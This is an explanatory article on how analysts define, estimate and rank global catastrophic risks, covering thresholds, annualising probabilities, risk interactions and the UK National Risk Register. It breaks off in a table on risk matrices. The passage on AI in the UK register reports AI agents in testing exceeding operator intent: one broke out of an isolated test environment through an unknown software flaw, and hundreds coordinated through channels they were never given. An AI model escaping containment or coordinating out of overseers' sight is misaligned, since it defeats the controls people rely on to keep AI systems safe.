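# How analysts rank global catastrophic risks and compare today's danger with earlier periods

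## What is being ranked, and what "more dangerous than before" can mean

Global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would seriously harm humanity worldwide. Analysts usually include nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments rank these dangers to decide what to prepare for, research institutes rank them to decide what to study, and forecasters estimate their probabilities. Some analysts also ask whether the present is more dangerous than earlier periods.

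The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and a 2008 book he edited with Milan Ćirković brought "global catastrophic risk" into wider use, according to *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* by Jehn, Engler and colleagues. They counted about ten publications using these terms in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023. Researchers still disagree on what both terms mean, so two rankings with the same title can measure different things.

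### The basic terms

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events large enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Its examples of threats are nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, abrupt climate change, and accidents or attacks involving emerging technologies. The Act also defines a smaller event, a "catastrophic incident", as a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or disruption in one area. None of these definitions includes a number, so assessors have to decide how many deaths, or how much lost output, would set civilization back.

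Most scholars use the term existential risk more broadly than Congress did. Bostrom's definition covers extinction and any other outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, such as a collapse without recovery or a permanent world tyranny. The philosopher Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects plain extinction as a definition, partly because humanity is bound to die out eventually. But applying the broader definition requires specifying what humanity's potential is, and Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) call the usual definition "deeply ambiguous" for this reason in *Climate Endgame*, a research agenda on worst-case warming. They prefer to speak of extinction risk and to count people. Extinction also needs a numerical threshold, and some forecasting studies treat a population below 5,000 as extinct.

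A hazard is a source of possible catastrophe, such as a volcano, a virus or an AI system. Kemp and colleagues split risk into the hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability, and their response, so the hazard alone does not determine how much harm follows. In their example, a cyclone wrecks a power grid just before a heat wave, and the heat kills people whom air conditioning would have saved. A risk factor is a condition that makes other catastrophes more likely or more severe, though it need not be a catastrophe itself. Great-power rivalry is the standard example, since it makes war more likely and cooperation against a pandemic harder.

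An emerging risk is new or changing fast, so its past frequency is of little use in estimating it. The International Risk Governance Council, a Swiss foundation, also counts familiar risks that appear in unfamiliar conditions. Influenza is an old hazard, for example, but a laboratory that can alter the virus creates new conditions for it.

### Where to draw the line

Researchers who define catastrophe numerically use very different thresholds. Kemp and colleagues use two, a loss of 10% of the world's population to mark a catastrophe with historical precedent and 25% to mark one without, and they concede that both are "partly arbitrary". A paper submitted to the UN's disaster office sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the first assessment written under the 2022 Act, compares this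 definition with others. The World Economic Forum requires only that an event harm a significant proportion of world GDP, population or natural resources. Surveys about AI tend to use lower thresholds, as in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Source | What it defines | Deaths | Share of 8 billion people | Other conditions |
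|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp and colleagues | Global catastrophic risk | 2 billion | 25% | Must also severely disrupt critical systems such as food |
| Kemp and colleagues | Global decimation risk | 800 million | 10% | Same |
| UN paper, in Willis and colleagues | Global catastrophic risk | Over 10 million | 0.13% | Or over $10 trillion in damage |
| MIT | Catastrophic outcome from AI | Over 1 million | 0.013% | Or over $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms |
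| Forecasting Research Institute | Major AI-driven harm event | 50 | Under 0.000001% | Or $100 billion in damage |

Any headline figure depends heavily on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. In the MIT study, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organizations and governments added no new safeguards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of a major AI-driven harm event by the end of 2050 at 62%. Damage of $100 billion is enough to meet either definition, and a single large hurricane can cause that much, so neither result is an estimate of how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity.

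A low threshold also includes harms that nobody means to rank. Willis and colleagues point out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so the UN paper's definition makes sense only if it is limited to new and fairly sudden events. But that limit also excludes slow harms.

The choice has caused the most argument over climate change. Willis and colleagues tested climate change against the 25% threshold and found no published study that suggested a single event killing 2 billion people, nor evidence of an indirect route such as a collapse of world food supplies. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes this passage to support the view that climate change is serious but not existential. Kemp and colleagues reply, in effect, that hardly anyone has looked. They argue that warming might set off wars or leave survivors of some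 other disaster unable to recover, and that researchers have concentrated on warming of 2 °C or less. Both points can be true, but a gap in the literature is weaker evidence of safety than studies that searched for such a route and failed to find one.

A fixed death-toll threshold also makes it harder to compare periods. Ten million deaths would have been 0.4% of the world's population in 1950 and would be about 0.13% now. Anyone who uses such a threshold to count catastrophes per century will find more of them in centuries with larger populations, even if each person's chance of dying in one stays the same.

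### Records, models and judgement

Once analysts have fixed a threshold, they need a basis for estimating the probability of crossing it. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard that might end or cripple civilization. The estimates were based on records of past events, causal models or human judgement, except for a few based on purely philosophical arguments.

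Records are the simplest to use. The analyst divides the number of times an event has happened by the years of observation to get an annual chance. But rare events leave few records. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid strike with a true chance of 0.4% a year. A century of observation has about a 67% chance of containing no strike, and an analyst who relied on the count alone would then put the risk at zero. Near misses help, because asteroids that pass close by are evidence of how often others hit. Records also mislead when conditions change. Air travel, megacities and factory farming may have made pandemics more likely than the past suggests, while better safety standards should have made laboratory accidents rarer.

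A causal model breaks an event with no good precedent into steps that have precedents. For a pandemic to begin with influenza research, a worker must first catch the virus, and the laboratory must then fail to contain it. The analyst multiplies the chance of the infection by the chance of a containment failure given an infection. Engineers draw larger versions as fault trees, in which "and" and "or" gates show which combinations of failures would make the system fail. A Bayesian network serves the same purpose and can also handle failures that make other failures more likely.

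The method's main merit is its transparency, but every disagreement about the inputs carries through to the answer when they are multiplied. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used this two-step model for influenza research. The virologist Ron Fouchier used it too, and his results differ from theirs by a factor of more than ten million.

For the rest, analysts rely on human judgement, which ranges from one scholar's guess to surveys and structured group exercises. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their sources relied on it at least in part, including every source that dealt with AI. They rate unaided individual opinion very low for its handling of uncertainty, because experts are prone to overconfidence and rarely train themselves to correct for it. They want much wider use of structured methods.

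A probability from a long record is a frequency, while one from an expert is a degree of belief, which the expert should revise as evidence arrives. Both appear as percentages, and a ranking can list them together with no note that they differ. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) observes that the data are more robust for natural threats, where the chance of extinction is extremely low, and that the uncertainty is far greater for threats that people create. So the risks at the top of a list of existential risks usually have the least evidence behind them.

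### Four meanings of "more dangerous"

Someone who calls the present more dangerous than the past may be making any of four claims:

1. The annual chance of a catastrophe is higher.
2. The possible loss is larger: the worst plausible catastrophe would destroy more.
3. The expected loss is higher. Expected loss is the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its chance, added up over all outcomes.
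4. People now have more influence over what follows, because their choices will settle how safe later generations are.

With nuclear weapons, the chance of a catastrophe and its possible size can move in opposite directions. The world's arsenals peaked at over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and have since fallen to about 12,500, so the largest possible nuclear war is now smaller. But in recent years, tension between nuclear powers has grown, leaders have talked more freely about using the weapons, and arms-control treaties have lapsed. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report both trends. If the second trend has made war more likely than it was in the late 1980s, the present is more dangerous in terms of likelihood but less dangerous in terms of maximum size.

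Whether expected loss has risen or fallen then depends on how much the probability and the death toll have each changed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the annual chance of nuclear war doubles from 0.5% to 1% while the likely death toll falls from 4 billion to 1.5 billion. Expected deaths fall from 20 million a year to 15 million. If the toll falls only to 3 billion, expected deaths rise to 30 million a year. Real estimates of the toll are uncertain enough to allow either result. One modelling team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States would kill over 5 billion people, mostly because smoke would block sunlight and crops would fail. Another team expects much less soot and milder effects.

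The danger of a period is separate from how much people can influence the future during it. A calm decade in which governments agree on lasting rules for a new weapon may do more for later safety than a dangerous decade in which nothing they try works. An argument that the present is unusually important therefore does not show that a catastrophe is unusually likely. Even if the annual chance of one is high, people may be unable to lower it.

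The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to estimate likelihood and consequences separately, and to forecast whether global catastrophic and existential risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. The law does not specify what counts as a rise in that forecast, so a one-word answer would leave readers unsure what it meant.

### Putting different horizons on one scale

Estimates also cover different periods. The Act calls for a 30-year horizon, while other assessments cover the next two or five years, the period to 2050, or the rest of the century. A 10% chance over five years is a far greater danger than a 10% chance over a hundred years. Analysts can compare the two by converting each to an annual chance.

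Let *h* be the annual chance of an event and *T* the number of years. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *h*. The chance of getting through *T* years in a row is (1 − *h*)^*T*. The chance *p* of at least one event in the period is whatever remains:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

To go from a period to a single year, solve for *h*:

*h* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)

The UK government puts the chance of a pandemic over five years in the 5% to 25% band. At the lower end, *h* = 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 1.0% a year. At the upper end, *h* = 1 − 0.75^(1/5), or about 5.6% a year. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six, which gives *h* = 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), or about 0.18% a year. We can then use the first formula to convert these annual chances to any other horizon. Over the Act's 30 years, Ord's figure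 becomes about 5.3%.

Dividing *p* by the number of years gives nearly the same answer when *p* is small, but the error grows as *p* does. Dividing 25% by five gives 5.0% a year instead of 5.6%. For the 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event between mid-2026 and the end of 2050, division gives 2.5% a year and the formula gives 3.9%.

The conversion puts the pandemic estimate and Ord's estimate on the same time scale but does not adjust for severity. A pandemic bad enough for a national register is a much smaller event than the permanent ruin of humanity, so a probability about thirty times as high (5.6% versus 0.18%) does not make pandemics thirty times as important.

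The formula also assumes that the chance is the same every year, which is reasonable for asteroids but poor for AI, where the systems in use can change within months. When the chance varies, analysts must multiply the yearly chances of avoiding the catastrophe, (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) and so on, and subtract the product from one. Annual chances of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 12.5% give a five-year total of about 25%, the same as a steady 5.6% a year. But 5.6% is more than five times the true figure in the first year and less than half of it in the fifth. Someone comparing this year with 1962 needs the first-year figure, which cannot be calculated from the five-year total alone.

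## Drawing up the list when risks cause and worsen one another

Before estimating any probabilities, analysts must decide who draws up the list of risks, how finely to divide them, how severe an event must be to qualify, and what period to cover. Any of these choices can change the final ranking.

Congress largely settled which threats the US assessment would cover when it named six kinds in the 2022 Act. Academic writers usually choose for themselves. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviews climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI as four of the biggest risks. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, complain that most texts on existential risk concentrate on a similar handful of hazards without explaining why. They add that the hazards are chosen by a narrow group, mostly based in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, whose values affect what they count as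 a danger. Someone who thinks humanity's potential lies in overcoming its biological limits may list slower technological progress as a risk, while someone else may list faster progress. Cremer and Kemp want public deliberation to settle such disputes. Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, propose involving a wider group of experts, with specialists from many fields summarizing the evidence and a group of editors combining their work and keeping it up to date.

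The severity threshold then determines which risks make the list. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, call the usual thresholds for deaths and damage arbitrary. They find it more meaningful to define a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. But an assessor who uses that definition must first judge how much the system can withstand. A threshold based on the size of the hazard is easier to apply but can exclude important events. For example, many lists include supervolcanoes but not smaller eruptions, although Cremer and Kemp note that a smaller eruption could also be catastrophic if it set off failures in critical infrastructure.

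The time horizon can reverse the ranking of two risks. Suppose, with invented figures, that the annual chance of a nuclear catastrophe is a steady 0.2%, while the chance of one from some new technology is zero for ten years and 0.4% a year after that. Nuclear catastrophe is the more likely of the two over ten years, at 2% compared with zero, but the technological catastrophe is more likely over thirty years, at 7.7% compared with 5.8%.

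### Splitting and merging

How finely the list divides the risks has the same effect, but readers are less likely to notice it. Each column of the table below groups the same six invented probabilities for the coming century differently. The table assumes that at most one of the six catastrophes happens, so that the probabilities can be added.

| Rank | Three broad items | Pandemics split in two | Everything split |
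|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pandemics, 5.0% | AI, 4.5% | Engineered pathogen, 3.0% |
| 2 | AI, 4.5% | Nuclear war, 4.0% | Deliberate nuclear war, 2.5% |
| 3 | Nuclear war, 4.0% | Engineered pathogen, 3.0% | Loss of control of AI, 2.3% |
| 4 | | Natural pandemic, 2.0% | Misuse of AI, 2.2% |
| 5 | | | Natural pandemic, 2.0% |
| 6 | | | Accidental nuclear war, 1.5% |

Pandemics rank first in the left-hand column and third and fourth in the middle one. Anyone who wants a particular risk at the top can merge its variants and split the other risks. Analysts can guard against this by fixing the categories before they collect estimates, publishing figures for each variant as well as the combined risk, and checking whether a different grouping changes the ranking.

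No grouping of risks is correct for every purpose. Avin and colleagues begin with "natural pandemic" as one scenario, then point out that a pandemic due to poor veterinary surveillance calls for different policies from one due to a laboratory accident. Separating pandemics by cause in this way suits someone assigning prevention work. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord does not class even naturally arising pandemics as a natural risk, because human activity may have made them more likely to start and has made it easier for them to spread. He reserves the "natural" category for risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, where humanity's long survival is good evidence that they are unlikely to end it. His grouping suits someone choosing a method of estimation.

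### Sorting by what fails

Most lists sort risks by hazard, often under headings such as natural and human-made. Avin and colleagues break each scenario into three parts instead:

1. The critical system that fails. These systems range from physical and biogeochemical ones, through cells and organs, up to ecosystems and the networks that supply food, health care and power.
2. The mechanism that spreads the harm worldwide. Air and ocean currents can do this, as can transport and digital networks, or anything that copies itself, such as a virus or a computer worm.
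3. The failure to prevent or limit the harm. It may lie with individuals, with institutions, or with the arrangements between countries.

In the asteroid example, people lack the technology to deflect the object, the impact spreads dust around the world, and the dust blocks enough sunlight to ruin the food supply.

They applied the first two steps to eight scenarios and found that asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nuclear wars could all cause hunger by reducing sunlight. Ways of producing food without photosynthesis would therefore help in all three cases. When analysts list hazards separately, they split that benefit across three rows, and in each row it may look too small to justify the cost.

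The third part covers dangers that a list of hazards would not show separately. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident, for instance, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. Avin and colleagues left this part out of their table because it would quickly multiply the entries. A laboratory accident alone could involve unskilled staff, bad incentives, too little money or weak international monitoring.

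The scheme is better at finding gaps than at ranking. Its table counts the scenarios that could damage a system but leaves out how likely each one is, so a system exposed to three unlikely dangers can look more important than one exposed to a single probable danger. Avin and colleagues accept that priorities also depend on probability, cost and how well a measure works.

### The case against ranking hazards one by one

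Cremer and Kemp object more broadly that scoring each hazard alone misses much of the risk, because harm also depends on vulnerability and on other hazards. One of their examples is stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. It does not appear to be a global catastrophic threat in itself. But if a nuclear war or a large eruption stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had masked would return quickly. An assessor who scored the spraying and the war separately would miss the risk from their combination.

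They also reject the division between direct existential risks and risk factors. They argue that nobody understands society or the climate well enough to separate the two, so the "direct" label goes to whichever hazard has the most complete story. In their view, this is why AI often ranks above climate change, even though there is much more data on climate change. They would ask how much something raises the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world, and by what plausible routes, rather than whether it is an existential risk.

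The criticism about complete stories does not fit Ord's treatment of climate change well. He puts the existential risk from climate change at about one in a thousand over a century, mainly because there could be a mechanism that nobody has thought of. He compares such a mechanism to nuclear winter, the cooling caused by smoke from burning cities, which researchers identified only in 1982 and 1983, almost four decades after the first atomic bombs.

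Ord also doubts that combinations of disasters add much risk. Two independent events that each have a one in 100 chance will coincide only one time in 10,000. Even when one event makes the other more likely, the added risk can still be small. Suppose extreme warming has a one in 20 chance of happening and would multiply the existential risk from natural pandemics by ten. Ord puts the pandemic risk at about one in 10,000 per century, so the increase is 0.05 × 9 × 0.01%, or 0.0045 percentage points. The increase is much bigger if the affected risk is already large. Ord thinks that the strain of climate change on governments might raise the biggest risks, such as AI or engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. A risk of 10% would then rise by one percentage point, over 200 times the increase in the pandemic example.

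This narrows Cremer and Kemp's criticism but doesn't refute it. An analyst with limited time should look first at whatever worsens the largest risks. Ord roughly guesses that climate change adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points as a risk factor, up to ten times its direct contribution, so its rank depends on which figure the analyst uses. He also says that few people have tried to construct the strongest cases of interacting risks, so the totals may be small partly because of a lack of effort.

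Even if the critics are right about how catastrophes develop, governments still need a list of hazards to assign work, because vaccines and missile-warning systems require different specialists, budgets and agencies. Avin and colleagues suggest that a policymaker responsible for a given risk could use their classification to look up whom to call. Ord worries that without such boundaries, people could relabel whatever they already wanted to do as reducing existential risk, since better education and many other good things probably reduce it a little. They could then neglect the narrow problems where a few more specialists would make a difference. Cremer and Kemp also do not want researchers to stop studying hazards.

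Baum and Barrett offer a way to keep the list and still account for the connections. They put all the risks into one study and compare actions by their effect on the total. Let *P*₀ be the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause if nobody takes the action, *P*ₐ the chance if someone does, *X* the severity of a catastrophe and *C* the cost of the action. Its cost-effectiveness is then:

(*P*₀ − *P*ₐ) × *X* / *C*

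Because the formula uses the total probability of catastrophe, it counts all the benefit of a measure that makes three hazards less likely, without double counting. *X* cancels out when the analyst compares two actions, so there is no need to put a value on the end of civilization. However, as Baum and Barrett acknowledge, this treats every catastrophe as equally severe. The analyst must also estimate how an action would change the total probability, which is usually harder than estimating the chance of a single hazard.

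### Great-power competition

Rivalry between the most powerful states is the hardest item to place, because analysts can list it as a hazard, as a risk factor or as a cause under another risk.

An analyst who treats war as a hazard puts it on the list and counts the catastrophes it causes directly. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%, a 40-fold range.

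Competition can also be part of the risk from AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China to build AI far more capable than people would carry three dangers: the other side might win, the race might start a war, or humanity might lose control of the systems. War becomes more likely partly because a race encourages states to automate nuclear decisions. AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes, so both sides might expect to win. Loss of control becomes more likely because developers in a hurry have reason to cut safety work.

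Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent attacker. They answer that the fear of losing those forces could be enough to make a state strike early in a crisis. If they are right, an analyst could file a resulting nuclear war under nuclear weapons, great-power rivalry or AI. Categories also overlap in lists of AI risks. The MIT study has one item for "competitive dynamics" and another for weapons and cyberattacks, and an arms race could contribute to both.

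The third option is to treat war as a risk factor and ask how much lower the total risk would be without it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war over some period. A global catastrophe follows with 10% probability if the war happens and 2% if it does not. The total chance of catastrophe is:

0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 2% = 2.0% + 1.6% = 3.6%

If war were impossible, the chance of catastrophe would be 2%, which is 1.6 percentage points lower. Cases with a war account for 2.0 points of the original risk, but 0.4 points of that would remain even without the war.

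A list of hazards can completely hide the 1.6 points. The next table, also with invented figures, divides the same totals among three hazards according to what actually kills people.

| Hazard | Chance if there is a war | Chance if there is no war | Overall chance | Reduction if war is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 6.0% | 0.2% | 1.36% | 1.16 points |
| AI | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.20% | 0.20 points |
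| Engineered pathogens | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.04% | 0.24 points |
| Total | 10.0% | 2.0% | 3.60% | 1.60 points |

A list based only on the overall chances would put nuclear weapons first and leave out war, although preventing war would reduce the total risk more than eliminating any one of the three hazards. But adding war as a fourth item at 1.6% would count the same catastrophes twice, and the column would sum to 5.2% when the true total is 3.6%.

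The calculation also assumes that war causes the whole difference between 10% and 2%. If hostile governments are more likely both to fight and to run reckless weapons programs, a treaty that prevented only the fighting would leave some of the extra danger. But the 2% includes any risk from rivalry that never turns into war, so ending the rivalry itself might reduce the risk by more than 1.6 points.

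Ord's estimate uses this third approach. He imagines that great-power war is ruled out for the next century, and guesses that this would remove about a tenth of all existential risk because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts the total risk at one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points. He considers the risk from asteroids far smaller than that, and concludes that people who care about existential risk should take work on peace between great powers as seriously as work on a named hazard.

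Ord's figure is a judgement, not the output of a model. His examples of great-power war are the two world wars and, "perhaps", the Cold War, so part of the tenth may come from hostility without direct fighting. His figure falls within the 80,000 Hours range of 0.05% to 2%, but that range covers only catastrophes that war causes directly, so the two estimates do not confirm each other.

Ord warns that figures for different risk factors need not add up to the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe with a 1% chance can happen only if there is both a war and a failure of laboratory security. Removing either one removes the whole 1%, so an analyst who tests them separately and adds the results would count a reduction of two percentage points, when the total risk is only one. Each figure is valid as long as analysts don't add it to the others or list it in the same column as the hazards.

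### AI's share of the total

The same problem affects a result about AI. In a 2026 survey from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) series, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the chance of one related to AI. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, and about 30% if it progresses slowly.

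The Institute calculated these shares by dividing each respondent's AI figure by that respondent's total, then taking the median of the results. This can give a different answer from dividing the median AI figure by the median total. For example, three invented respondents might give 1% for AI out of a total of 2%, 10% out of 15%, and 5% out of 50%. Their shares are 50%, 67% and 10%, so the median share is 50%. The median AI figure is 5% and the median total is 15%, which would give a share of 33%. The two methods happen to agree in the rapid scenario, where the median forecasts were 10% for AI and 15% for any cause.

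Each share applies only if its scenario comes true. To calculate an overall share, analysts would need the probability of each pace of progress and the total risk at that pace, so the midpoint between 30% and 67% has no particular meaning.

Respondents also disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a lower share rejected that premise and considered the main dangers outside AI substantial in their own right. Two experts could therefore agree on how likely a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is, and even on what part AI would play in it, and still report very different shares. The Institute's wording allows this, because it describes the catastrophes as "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in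 another. A pandemic whose makers used AI to design the virus fits the second description better than the first.

If the entanglement argument is right, a high share for AI does not imply a low share for other hazards. A nuclear war that starts because an AI system misreads a radar signal depends on both AI and nuclear weapons, so a survey about either could count it. A survey question can remove this ambiguity by stating a counting rule. It might count a catastrophe toward every hazard without which it would not have happened, in which case the shares can add up to well over 100%. Or it might count each catastrophe only toward the hazard that directly kills people. The shares then add up to 100%, but a pandemic that AI helped to design counts entirely as a pandemic.

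## Scoring likelihood and impact on a grid: the UK National Risk Register

The UK government compares risks by placing each one on a five-by-five grid, with its likelihood on one axis and the harm it would do to the country on the other. Companies and other governments use similar grids, usually called risk matrices. The *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It has 95 entries, including heatwaves, pandemics and an attack on a NATO ally. Eight are linked scenarios and the rest are standalone risks.

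### How departments score a risk

Each risk has an owner, normally the department that handles the subject day to day. An earlier internal guide to the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, gives the rules for listing a risk. In general, a risk needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For an attack, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that someone had the intent and the means, and that the UK was vulnerable. They also left out scenarios whose consequences resembled those of a more likely one, so a risk missing from the list is not necessarily improbable.

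The owner then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. This keeps departments from comparing a mild version of one risk with a severe version of another. The likelihood score applies to that scenario, not to the hazard in general. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill. An earlier online edition from the Cabinet Office also assumed that 2.5% of those with symptoms would die, which would mean roughly 860,000 deaths in a country of about 69 million people.

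The register gives a pandemic a 5–25% chance over five years, while the UK Health Security Agency puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25% over the same period, according to GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*. Both use reasonable worst-case scenarios, but the figures contradict each other only if those scenarios are equally severe. The agency may have assumed a milder pandemic, which would be more likely.

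Departments score likelihood in five bands. They assess accidents and natural hazards over five years and malicious risks over two. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the periods differ because malicious threats can change much more quickly. For an attack, departments weigh the attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. The table converts each band to an annual chance.

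| Score | Chance over the period | Annual chance, non-malicious (five years) | Annual chance, malicious (two years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 5.6% | Over 13.4% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.04% | Under 0.1% |

The same score therefore means a higher annual chance for an attack than for an accident, and an attack can score lower than an accident that is less likely in any given year. For example, an attack with a 4% chance over two years scores 3 and a flood with a 6% chance over five years scores 4, but the annual chance is 2.0% for the attack and 1.2% for the flood.

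Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and the international order. Under the earlier internal guide, departments filled in a spreadsheet of indicators such as deaths, evacuations and public outrage, each scored from zero to five. Officials combined these into a single impact score. The current method bases the result on the most severe consequences, so a risk can be "catastrophic" without killing many people.

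Finally, outside experts challenge the scores. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes panels of technical and scientific specialists, each with an independent chair. The government's online register has shown the remaining uncertainty with error bars for both likelihood and impact, as in the Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*.

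### Where four of the main risks fall

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5 (catastrophic) | 5–25% |
| Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water | 5 (catastrophic) | 5–25% |
| National power outage | 5 (catastrophic) | Low |
| Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies | 4 (significant) | 1–5% |

For the power outage, an earlier edition gave a chance of 1–5%, as The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported.

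Pandemic and water failure share a cell, and *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), by the Business Continuity Institute, a professional body, calls them the most severe risks facing the UK. Officials raised water failure's impact score to 5 in this edition of the register because further analysis had found much larger effects on essential services. Pandemic reached the cell for different reasons, so the shared position does not imply that a water failure would kill hundreds of thousands of people.

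The nuclear entry covers only a nuclear strike by a state that wrongly believes an attack is imminent. It excludes cases that involve Britain or its allies, so it leaves out a war between Russia and the United States. The government also withholds some highly sensitive risks, so the public grid doesn't give an official estimate of the risk of nuclear war.

The grid is poorly suited to ranking global catastrophes because its top impact score has no upper limit. Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe per century comes to about 0.9% over five years. On the UK scale, the permanent ruin of humanity would therefore score 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood. A failure of the water supply also scores 5 for impact, but scores 4 for likelihood.

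### Why AI has no place on the grid

The register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. Officials class AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance as chronic risks, which are long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The government assesses these separately, and its *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 of them. When departments update an acute risk, they must also show how chronic risks affect it. For example, a department that scores a cyber attack should allow for AI making such attacks faster and easier to launch.

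In February 2026 the government received a parliamentary question on whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The reply from the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), *Artificial Intelligence*, did not commit either way. He said that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology included loss-of-control scenarios, but he gave no likelihood or impact for them. The guide to the July edition still lists AI as a chronic risk and describes new entries for digital failures and cyber attacks, but none for loss of control.

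The chronic label suits some of AI's effects, such as a slow loss of trust as fake videos spread, but it suits loss of control less well. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told parliament about a series of incidents over the summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). One agent exploited an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels that nobody had meant to give them. Narayan stressed that all the incidents arose in testing or development, and that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. None was a national emergency, but each was a discrete event.

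The government has also committed £115 million to two programmes to prepare for AI emergencies, one for AI biosecurity and one for responding to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes an acute risk when it warns that a major AI incident could unfold faster and spread wider than those governments are used to.

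Chronic risks can still be scored. Under the earlier internal guide, departments could describe a chronic risk as an increase over a stated period and assess it with the others. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) explains that the government later separated chronic risks from acute ones to make the register easier for emergency planners to use. That is a reasonable choice for planners, but it leaves no official figure for AI to compare with a pandemic's. AI's absence from the grid doesn't show whether officials consider it a smaller or larger danger than a pandemic.

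To make the comparison, an assessor would first have to write an AI scenario as specific as the pandemic one, stating how many people are affected and which services are lost. The assessor would then have to choose a time horizon. The rules imply five years for an accidental loss of control, because it is not malicious. But the government uses two years for malicious risks because those threats change quickly, and that reason applies to AI as well. The assessor would also have to avoid counting AI-assisted cyber attacks twice, since their likelihood may already be included in the cyber scores.

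### The mathematical case against grids

The best-known criticism of risk grids comes from the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox's 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* A grid's ratings are supposed to track expected loss, but Cox showed that a grid can give the same rating to risks with very different expected losses, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

Suppose, for example, that impact depends only on deaths, and that 1–10 deaths score 1, 10–100 score 2, 100–1,000 score 3, 1,000–10,000 score 4, and anything higher scores 5. These bands are invented, but likelihood uses the UK bands. The analyst multiplies the two scores, as many users of grids do, although the UK guide only plots them.

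| Risk | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Likelihood × impact | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 1,100 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 66 |
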